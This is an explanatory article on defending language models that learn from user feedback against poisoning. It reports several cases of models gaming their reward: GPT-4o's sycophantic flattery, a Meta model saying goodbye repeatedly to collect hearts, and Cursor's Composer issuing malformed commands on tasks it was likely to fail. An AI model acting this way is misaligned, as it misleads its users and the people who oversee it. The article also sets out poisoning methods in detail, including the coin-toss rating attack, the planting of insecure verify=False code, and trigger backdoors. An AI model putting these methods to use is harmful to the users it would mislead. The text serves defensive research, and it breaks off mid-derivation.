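# Robust Aggregation Against Poisoning of Models That Learn Continually From User Corrections

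## How a deployed model learns from its users, and who can abuse it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its predictions depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training the model on example text and on people's judgments of its answers. Most developers used to leave the weights unchanged after releasing a model, until the next version. Some now continue training after release, using corrections from users. A correction is any user signal that the operator intends to use to change future answers, such as a thumbs-down, a rewritten sentence, a declined suggestion, or a message saying that a date was wrong.

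One set of weights usually serves everybody, so one person's correction can change what the model tells other users. Poisoning means submitting corrections to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants, for example by repeating a false news story or writing insecure code. Robust aggregation is a family of defences that combine many people's input so that a dishonest minority can shift the result only a little. It grew out of the statistics of the 1960s, and statisticians devised the first such methods for data with a few bad readings. User corrections are harder to handle because honest users disagree with one another and hardly anyone corrects any given answer.

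### From one correction to a new model

A user types a prompt, the model answers, and the user may react, though usually they don't. The operator's software logs the prompt, the answer and any reaction, and a filter may discard some of these records. The operator then combines the remaining corrections into one change to the model, using a procedure called the aggregation rule. In ordinary training, the rule is a plain average. The training software computes a gradient for each correction, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would best fit that correction. It then averages the gradients and updates the weights in the resulting direction. The operator tests the updated model and, if it passes, replaces the old model with it. Users then react to the new model's answers, and their corrections become the next round of data, so an error that survives one round affects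 the data for the next.

A thumb or a heart carries a single bit. An accepted or rejected suggestion does too, but users give that signal in the course of their work, and the volume is far larger. An edit supplies replacement text. A stated fact arrives as ordinary conversation, and until recently developers had no good way to train on it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) introduces a method that compares the model's original answer with the answer it would have given had it already seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second. Using the method on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses how broadly such updates should apply. For example, a user who asks for a shorter email has probably not asked for shorter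 emails for everyone. One message may also imply several changes that hold under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

Operators also differ in what they update and how often. Many collect feedback for weeks or months and then run preference tuning, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Others run reinforcement learning on live traffic, converting each user reaction into a numerical reward and updating the weights several times a day. A third option is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small module of added weights, which takes little compute to train and is easy to remove. An operator can also store corrections as text in a shared memory and supply them to the model when a similar question comes up. A false entry can then take effect immediately, but the operator can delete it just as quickly. These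 approaches can be combined. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that gathers knowledge from a model's use, consolidates it into the model and redeploys the model to gather more.

### Two loss functions

Preference tuning works by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the model's behaviour disagrees with the feedback. Experimenters who poison models through ratings have mostly worked with two losses, and both start from the same quantity:

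$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here θ denotes the weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with those weights gives answer y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the model before the update. So r_θ is positive when training has made an answer more likely and negative when training has made it less likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l:

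$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\,m)\big],\qquad m=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The margin m is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the dataset 𝒟 of logged comparisons. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant; the larger it is, the less the model has to depart from the reference to reach a given loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews the derivation, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward R(x, y) and that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)). The model that maximizes average reward, minus a penalty weighted by β for departing from the reference, gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(R(x,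 y)/β). Solving for R gives β times r_θ(x, y), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves the DPO loss, so the operator never has to estimate R separately.

Users rarely compare two answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues in *KTO* (2024), needs only a good-or-bad label f on a single answer, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down:

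$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_f\,\big(1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)]\big)\big)\big]$$

The reference point z_0(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference, which is the average of r_θ over the answers the current model would give to x. A thumbs-up therefore rewards the model for raising an answer's probability by more than this average. The weight λ_f is λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. *SLIME* (2026) notes that adjusting these two values lets KTO cope with data in which one kind of rating is far rarer. In the version that Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues attacked in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), both weights equal one.

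Neither formula has a term for who sent the correction or whether it is true. When an update begins, the model and its reference are identical, so every r_θ is zero, and the gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability is as large for a malicious rating as for an honest one. As training continues, the gradient from a DPO pair grows while the model still ranks the pair the "wrong" way, up to twice its initial size, so a false comparison that contradicts the rest of the data gains influence. In KTO, the gradient shrinks as r_θ moves away from the reference point in either direction. Hillel and colleagues' attack worked under both losses, even though KTO might seem safer because of this shrinking gradient.

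### Two systems in use

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, gives the fullest public account of the loop. The training signal was the Love Reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. About one message in a thousand gets one. The team collected a million examples from production traffic, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. They then ran reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which produced four answers at a time. Reward models scored the answers, and the update used the best. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on expert judgments, also scored the answers, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

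The team built three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3) and assigned real users to them at random, with at least a million prompts per version. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness scores fell by 4%. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness scores fell by 16%. The 0.3 version also said goodbye more often, sometimes turn after turn. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, against 0.72% at baseline, apparently because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. This accidental pattern changed how the model closed its conversations without any attack, which suggests that a deliberate pattern could do at least as much.

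Users tend not to reward refusals, even proper ones, so the study's team tried removing such data with a safety classifier. This helped little, so they did no major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. That reward penalises harmful answers, but it would presumably miss a false, harmless-looking claim about a company's accounts. The measured gain also rests on few hearts. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a 9.7% gain is 97 extra hearts per million prompts, so a group that could place a hundred hearts in the right version would have roughly doubled the gain or erased it, though random assignment makes it hard to target a particular version.

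Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described a much faster loop. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. Rolling out a new version of the weights (a checkpoint) and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

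In March 2026 the company extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. The company gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts them to rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The team also found that its data filter had affected what Composer learned. The filter discarded examples with malformed commands, so those examples carried no penalty, and Composer began to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

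Cursor's user data are now used to train more than its own models. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that include user interactions. The announcement does not say how often the model is updated. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the product was renamed Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

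### What the attacker controls

Hillel and colleagues give the narrowest useful description of an attacker, an ordinary user who chooses the prompt and the rating while the model always writes the answer. The attacker cannot alter the logs, the training code or anyone else's ratings. They write that developers have regarded feedback from such users as low-risk because developers expect thousands of honest users to outweigh one dishonest one, they assume preference tuning changes tone but not knowledge, and a user cannot dictate the text of a training example. The last reason is weaker than it sounds, since a prompt can ask for almost any text. It also fails where the model learns from users' edits or stated facts, because the attacker writes that text.

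A realistic threat model includes one person running many fake accounts (a Sybil attack) and several people agreeing on what to rate and when. These attackers can also use the public model to check whether their last batch of ratings worked, then adjust the next.

Statisticians describe such mixtures of good and bad data with Huber's contamination model, from 1964:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P+\varepsilon\,Q$$

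A fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution P that the analyst wants to learn about, and the remaining fraction ε comes from an arbitrary distribution Q. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) applies this contamination model to preference data, where Q consists of comparisons with flipped labels.

Bad labels can also be honest mistakes. According to the same paper, preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels. A small group of attackers can therefore hide among the honest mistakes.

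More data does not remove the uncertainty that attackers introduce. Suppose attackers send 10% of the ratings on an answer and 54% of all ratings are positive. If every attacker voted yes, the honest approval rate is about 49%; if every attacker voted no, it is 60%. Another million ratings with the same share from attackers would measure the 54% more precisely but leave that range as wide as before, so the operator still could not tell whether most honest users approve. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) states the general result that consistent estimation is impossible while ε, the contaminated fraction of the data, stays constant. An estimate is consistent if it closes in on the truth as data accumulate.

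Huber's attacker is also rather weak, since Q does not depend on the honest data. *LARP* (2025) uses strong contamination, where the adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it. Attackers who submit feedback fall somewhere between the two, because they cannot delete honest corrections but can infer a good deal about them from the model's behaviour.

The original model also assumes that every data point is equally likely to be bad, and this gap matters more for user feedback. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) drops that assumption and gives each point its own probability of corruption. Attackers who care about one topic produce this kind of unevenness. Their global share is their fraction of all users or of all corrections, and their local share is their fraction of those who submit corrections on one topic. Suppose a training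 set has 100,000 hearts, as in Meta's study, and 100 of them come from attackers who all rate answers about one small company, while 50 honest users left a heart on that subject. The attackers' global share is 0.1% and their local share is two thirds.

### Where a defence can sit

The operator can step in at four points in the loop, starting with the account. An operator can limit how many corrections one account submits, give new accounts less weight, or look for accounts that act together. These measures depend on accounts being hard to create or hard to disguise.

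The operator can next compare each correction with other evidence, such as other users' corrections or a reference model's judgment. This risks discarding the most valuable corrections, because a lone expert who knows that the model is wrong looks much like a lone attacker.

Third, an operator can change how updates are combined, replacing the plain average with a rule that limits how far any one user or small group can shift the weights. Applying such a rule does not require knowing which corrections are true, so it offers little help once attackers are the majority on a topic.

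The last step is releasing the new model. Cursor runs its regression tests at this point. Han and colleagues propose also checking each candidate's predicted rate of hearts, which they found had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate across ten model versions. But the predictor learned from the same hearts as the model, so poisoned hearts could skew both. Broad tests can also miss poisoning. Hillel and colleagues' poisoned models kept nearly the same general benchmark scores as before, and one false claim about one company would hardly affect the results of a suite of programming tasks. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for a person to check the model.

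## What has happened to systems that learned from the public

Organised groups have repeatedly tried to corrupt systems that learn from the public, and the clearest cases involve spam filters. There is much less evidence for language models. It consists of a famous chatbot that may not have been learning, a ChatGPT update that went wrong without any attacker, and recent campaigns that plant false text on web pages rather than misuse feedback buttons.

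### Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post on 25 March, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database. Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability despite what Microsoft described as extensive filtering and stress tests.

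Microsoft gave different causes in its other statements. In one, which Snopes (2016) printed, it attributed the trouble to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson instead told eWeek that some users had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which need not involve learning.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to reconstruct how users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00, and users spent nearly six hours provoking the bot, with little lasting effect. At about 16:50, someone found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, another user posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger thought the command was a hand-written rule, probably left over from early development, and noted that Microsoft's apology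 never mentioned it.

The blogger first wrote that repeated text entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations, but withdrew the claim a few hours later after searching for examples and finding none. The blogger also admitted to having no access to Tay's code. The Verge similarly reported, in an article also held in the AI Incident Database, that many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets were copies that users had asked for. Tay produced others without such a request. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism."

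That reply became the main evidence that the attack had changed the model. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Tay as a poisoning incident. According to the copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, the attackers skewed Tay's dataset until Tay repeated abusive language to innocent users. But *Exploring Possibility Space* argued that a model trained on a large body of old tweets could have produced the Gervais sentence without any attack. In *TayAndYou*, the researcher Smerity reported that many of the replies that drew attention, witty or offensive, were almost exact copies of older posts, including one from a month earlier, and thought it entirely possible that Tay did no learning after its launch.

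The record shows that a coordinated group got Tay, a public bot, to publish abuse within hours, but not that any user changed what Tay told other users, which poisoning requires. Showing that would take a comparison of Tay's answers to uninvolved users before and after 16:50, or access to Microsoft's training logs. Microsoft gave no details of how the model worked.

A less famous bot fits the definition better, although the only evidence is an anonymous comment that Exploring Possibility Space quotes. A developer reported that a home-made chatbot had turned racist a day or two after going live, and used the logs to trace the change to a single abusive user. Months later the bot had improved but still occasionally made racist remarks.

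### False "not spam" reports

Email providers have learned from their users' corrections for much longer than chatbot makers have. When someone moves a message out of the spam folder and marks it "not spam", the provider can use that label to train its filter. A spammer who controls enough accounts can send spam to those accounts and mark it "not spam".

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied fraudulent "not spam" votes using four months of voting data from a large web mail provider. Spammers were using bots to run hijacked accounts, which both sent spam and voted that it was not spam. The false votes led the filter to mislabel spam, so the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer. The team's detection method, which groups similar accounts, flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It found nearly ten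 times as many as earlier clustering methods designed to catch accounts that send spam.

The spammers had stolen the accounts from real people. An operator who trusts old accounts more than new ones would presumably have trusted many of these, so weighting by account age works better against new fake accounts than against stolen ones.

Google has described the same attack on Gmail. Bursztein (2018), who worked on anti-abuse at the company, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", and that there were at least four large malicious attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is a first-hand account of organised groups trying to poison a deployed model through its feedback channel, and the earlier study makes it easy to believe. However, Bursztein does not say how many accounts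 or reports each attempt involved, whether any let more spam through, or how Google recognised them.

The post is more specific about defences. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. He also recommends that, before releasing a new classifier, the operator run it and the old one on the same traffic and compare their outputs. The new classifier should also have to classify a fixed, hand-picked set of attacks and normal messages correctly.

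Bursztein notes, in discussing attackers who probe a filter, that limits on individual accounts give attackers a reason to acquire more accounts, and that black markets have grown up to sell them. Attackers are not always after money. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the average score of CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores.

A spam filter is easier to protect than a chatbot. It mostly chooses between two labels, and Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who skewed one part still had to get past the rest. A fixed test set can also cover common kinds of spam reasonably well, whereas broad tests of a language model can miss a narrow false claim. The spam cases show that attackers will organise at scale when they gain from false feedback, but not how often such an attack would succeed against a language model.

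### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

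Like Meta, OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals at once. Its GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so had probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

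No attacker took part, so the episode is evidence about how strongly user feedback can change a model, not about what a small group can do with it. The ratings came from ChatGPT's users at large, and if many of them lean the same way, the model moves that way. A few attackers who want something most users don't would need to supply a large share of the ratings on the inputs they target.

The episode is imprecise even as a measure of how strongly user feedback affects a model. OpenAI changed several things together and said only that each "may have played a part". It did not publish the weight on the new signal or the number of ratings behind it, and it did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta measures the effect of user feedback far better because it varied only the weight on hearts. OpenAI's account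 adds evidence that a change of this kind can get through a large company's release process.

Before release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the model because users had responded well. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please raters would naturally do well on such a test.

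### Poisoning communities in 2026

People who openly want to poison AI systems now have their own forums. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes the aim as feeding future models so much bad material that they become less useful. The best-known group is r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members post invented news, hoping AI systems will pick it up. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

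The group's most visible success came in June 2026, when Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Search Assist had apparently retrieved and summarised a planted web page, which requires no change to the model's weights, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" the story, which suggests training. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked".

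Commercial groups also plant text. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* cites moderators of a biohacking forum who said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their messages.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, were the first to systematically measure online discussion of action against AI. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities from November 2022 to June 2026, and identified 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) were about data poisoning as the study defined it. Many more were about tools that alter images to make them harder to train on, which the study counted separately.

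The team studied Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty code and text. Website owners can set up their sites to send this material to the crawlers that collect training data. The service's developer seems to do most of the work. This person wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the service's forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

Web crawlers do collect some of this material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve such text. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a published training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page among more than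 443 million documents.

Filters did little to keep out the faulty code. Human reviewers had found errors in two thirds of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, but when the team ran the code through a public pipeline for cleaning training data, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline checks whether code is well formed, not whether it works. User corrections pose the same problem, because a false statement of fact can be as well written as a true one.

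None of this shows that a model has changed, because Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the material and AI companies do not publish what their crawlers store. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The 564 archived documents exceed that number, but they contain miscellaneous errors and nonsense, and a backdoor requires documents that all train the model to give the same response.

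These communities mostly aim at text that companies scrape from the web. The study offers only weak evidence about feedback buttons, though, because its method would probably have missed a campaign against them. It sorted actions by the part of an AI system they targeted, with categories for data collection, training text, retrieval and running agents, but none for user feedback. Its search also began with a list of known tools and actions. After checking posts the search had passed over, the team estimated that it had caught nearly all the posts about image-altering tools but only 2% of miscellaneous actions. An agreement to press thumbs-down on certain answers needs no named tool, so the search would most likely have missed posts about one.

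### No confirmed case in a current language model

There is no publicly confirmed case of a small group changing a current language model through its feedback channel. PromptRiskDB reproduces incidents of training-data poisoning from MITRE ATLAS, including Tay and a 2020 case in which someone flooded a virus-sharing platform with mutated copies of one ransomware file, but neither of these involves a current language model. Meta expected abuse when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022, and it used the troll data it collected for research on filtering.

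Ciklopea's *Lost in Translation*, a translation company's blog post, repeats "a popular story" that GPT stopped speaking Croatian after Croatian users gave its answers too many bad ratings. Croatian users would have been a tiny fraction of all users but nearly everyone who rated Croatian answers. The story is hearsay, and even if true, it describes an accident rather than an attack.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Companies disclose little about their feedback data. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It published the detailed account only after the update had failed in public. Bursztein reported the Gmail attacks some months after they happened and without figures. An outsider who suspects poisoned ratings usually can't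 check, because the operator alone holds the logs. (Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate one another's corrections, is unusual in publishing its ratings.)

A successful narrow attack is also hard to notice. The sycophancy was obvious within days because it affected all kinds of conversations. If a model repeated one false claim about one small company, few people would ask the relevant question, and those who recognised the error would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

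Developers can take time to find the cause of even a conspicuous habit in a model. In 2026 OpenAI had to deal with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. The company had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors while training one "nerdy" personality, and neither attackers nor user ratings caused the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes the company's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as training data. The researcher Riedl told Northeastern University (2026) that a company may not discover such behaviour until months after it enters training.

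The silence is evidence against a string of attacks as conspicuous as the one on Tay, but only weak evidence against narrow attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups had succeeded independently. If the attacks were narrow and each had a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If they were conspicuous and each had a 50% chance, it would be about one in a thousand. Disclosure also depends on the attackers' motives. Protesters have a reason to publicise a success, while a company that had quietly improved what a chatbot says about its products would have a reason to keep it secret.

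## Experiments that poison language models through ratings

No one has confirmed an attack through ratings on a current language model, so the evidence that ratings alone can plant a falsehood comes from laboratory experiments. The central one is *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM. Using only prompts and ratings, they taught small models invented facts, false financial news and an insecure coding habit. Some of the effects were large, and others nearly vanished when the team changed the form of the test question. The results also raise the question of whether an attacker's power depends on the number of bad ratings or on their share of all ratings, which matters for every defence.

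### How a rating can teach a fact

A user can write a prompt that makes a false answer likely, even though the model writes the answer. The team's standard example is the "wag", an animal they made up. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin. On heads, the model is to reply that the wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails, that no such species is recognised. The attacker gives the first reply a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. In the operator's log, this looks like a user who liked one answer and disliked another. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with the question "What is a Wag?"

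Hillel and colleagues say an effective prompt needs three properties. It should resemble the question that other people will ask, so that what the model learns carries over to that question. It should elicit the false answer reasonably often, since the attacker can only reward answers that appear. And it should not make the false answer certain, because training then has almost nothing left to change.

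A simplified case shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose the prompt leaves the model two possible answers, and it gives the false one with probability p = σ(s), where s is the strength of its leaning towards that answer. The slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, so a thumbs-up moves s a good deal when p is small and hardly at all when p is near 1. But the false answer appears only a fraction p of the time. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to

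$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the model is evenly split, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Giving the true answer a thumbs-down whenever it appears doubles the push, which is still largest when the model is evenly split. If asked directly about wags, a model would almost never describe the animal, so a user who waited for that answer would rarely get to reward it. The coin toss brings p close to one half.

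The team also describes the attack as choosing prompts for which r_θ, the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, is near zero. But r_θ starts at zero for every prompt, so it cannot be what makes the coin toss special. The argument from uncertainty also applies mainly to KTO, the loss used to train on single ratings. DPO compares two answers, and in this simplified case the slope of its margin with respect to s is 1 for any p. With DPO, the coin toss helps mainly because it gets the model to produce both answers.

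GPT-5 followed the instruction and gave the false reply 43% of the time over five trials of 30 samples each. Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, did so 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model used for the main results, included the false sentence in 68% of its replies, sometimes with other text around it.

### Strong effects on forced choices

For most runs, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, and represented honest users' ratings. Training adjusted a small module of added weights and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then asked the model plain questions, with no coin toss. Some questions offered a choice between a true and a false statement. Others were open, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply contained the planted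 material.

| What the attack taught | Loss | Poisoned examples | False option chosen | False content in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the question added | no clear effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 34% before; 80.7% after | no clear effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary | 73% after | – |
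| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% after | 60% |
| Invented facts, larger run | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The fake news included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index and an emergency rise in interest rates. The untrained model already chose such claims 34% of the time, and the team considers its results conservative because the attack had to overcome this noise. But the model's weak preference for true financial news could equally have made it easy to shift. The attack raised the 34% figure by about 47 percentage points, close to the 46-point rise for invented animals under the plain coin toss.

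The coding attack taught the model to write `verify=False` when fetching data from a website. This setting turns off the check that the site is genuine, so someone could intercept the traffic. The code still works, and a programmer could easily miss the flaw. This attack is the clearest success in open answers, which are what users normally see. After training with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of open solutions contained the flaw, although the 53% on forced choices is close to chance.

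Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed.

### Weak effects on open answers

When the team asked open-ended questions about what a wag was or about the fake news, the poisoned model mostly answered as it had before the attack. The team tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned, and no combination made the model reliably state the planted facts. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false material appeared in 16% of answers to open-ended questions, but an attacker would rarely supply half of an operator's feedback.

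Hillel and colleagues suggest that teaching a model a new concept that conflicts with what it has already learned is harder than making it favour something it can already do. That fits the coding result, since `verify=False` surely appeared many times in the model's earlier training data. But the team also changed the training settings for the open tests, using a fifth of the forced-choice learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing. Some of the gap between the two columns of the table may come from these settings.

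The forced-choice test may also have been rather easy. The published configuration lists a single file of invented facts for both training and evaluation, so some of the options may have repeated sentences from training, which are easier to pick out than to produce unprompted.

In a comparison run, the team gave the attacker privileged access by putting the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of forced choices and stated it in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can evidently teach a factual claim. The attack seems to lose strength because what the model learns under a coin-toss prompt carries over poorly to a question asked without one. An attacker who can submit edits or stated facts is much closer to the privileged case.

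The DPO results are also weak, though the paper calls them comparable to those for KTO. It is unclear whether the 11% is the rate of false choices after training or the increase over the untrained model's 5%. The final rate was therefore either 11% or about 16%, far below the 51% and 65% under KTO. The attack did no worse in open answers, at 5%, than it did under KTO with the same amount of data. The experiment shows that the attack is not limited to KTO, but it gives little reason to think that an operator using DPO faces the same danger.

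### Number or fraction

The most worrying result for a large operator came from mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the fake news 73% of the time, even though the attacker supplied only 1% of the examples. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suggest that this is because all the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal" to that direction, meaning that it pushes the weights in unrelated directions and cancels little of the attack. They did not measure the angle between the poisoned and ordinary updates, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

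The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining rather than from training on ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The smallest model needed roughly the same number, although it was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

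The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on examples of how to respond. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

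In both studies, however, the clean data the researchers added had nothing to do with the attack. No honest document contradicts a made-up trigger phrase, and UltraFeedback contains no feedback from users denying that wags exist. In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues did include honest examples on the attacked subject (harmful requests followed by refusals), but always in the same number as the poisoned ones. The attacker's share of the examples on that subject therefore stayed at one half while the attacker's share of the whole dataset fell. The experiments show that unrelated data does not dilute an attack, but not what happens when more honest people address the same subject.

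The training procedure matters too. Suppose that n poisoned examples, out of N in all, each push the weights by g, and that the operator trains in batches of B examples with step size η. One pass through the data takes N/B steps, and on average a fraction n/N of each batch is poisoned. To a first approximation, the attacker moves the weights by
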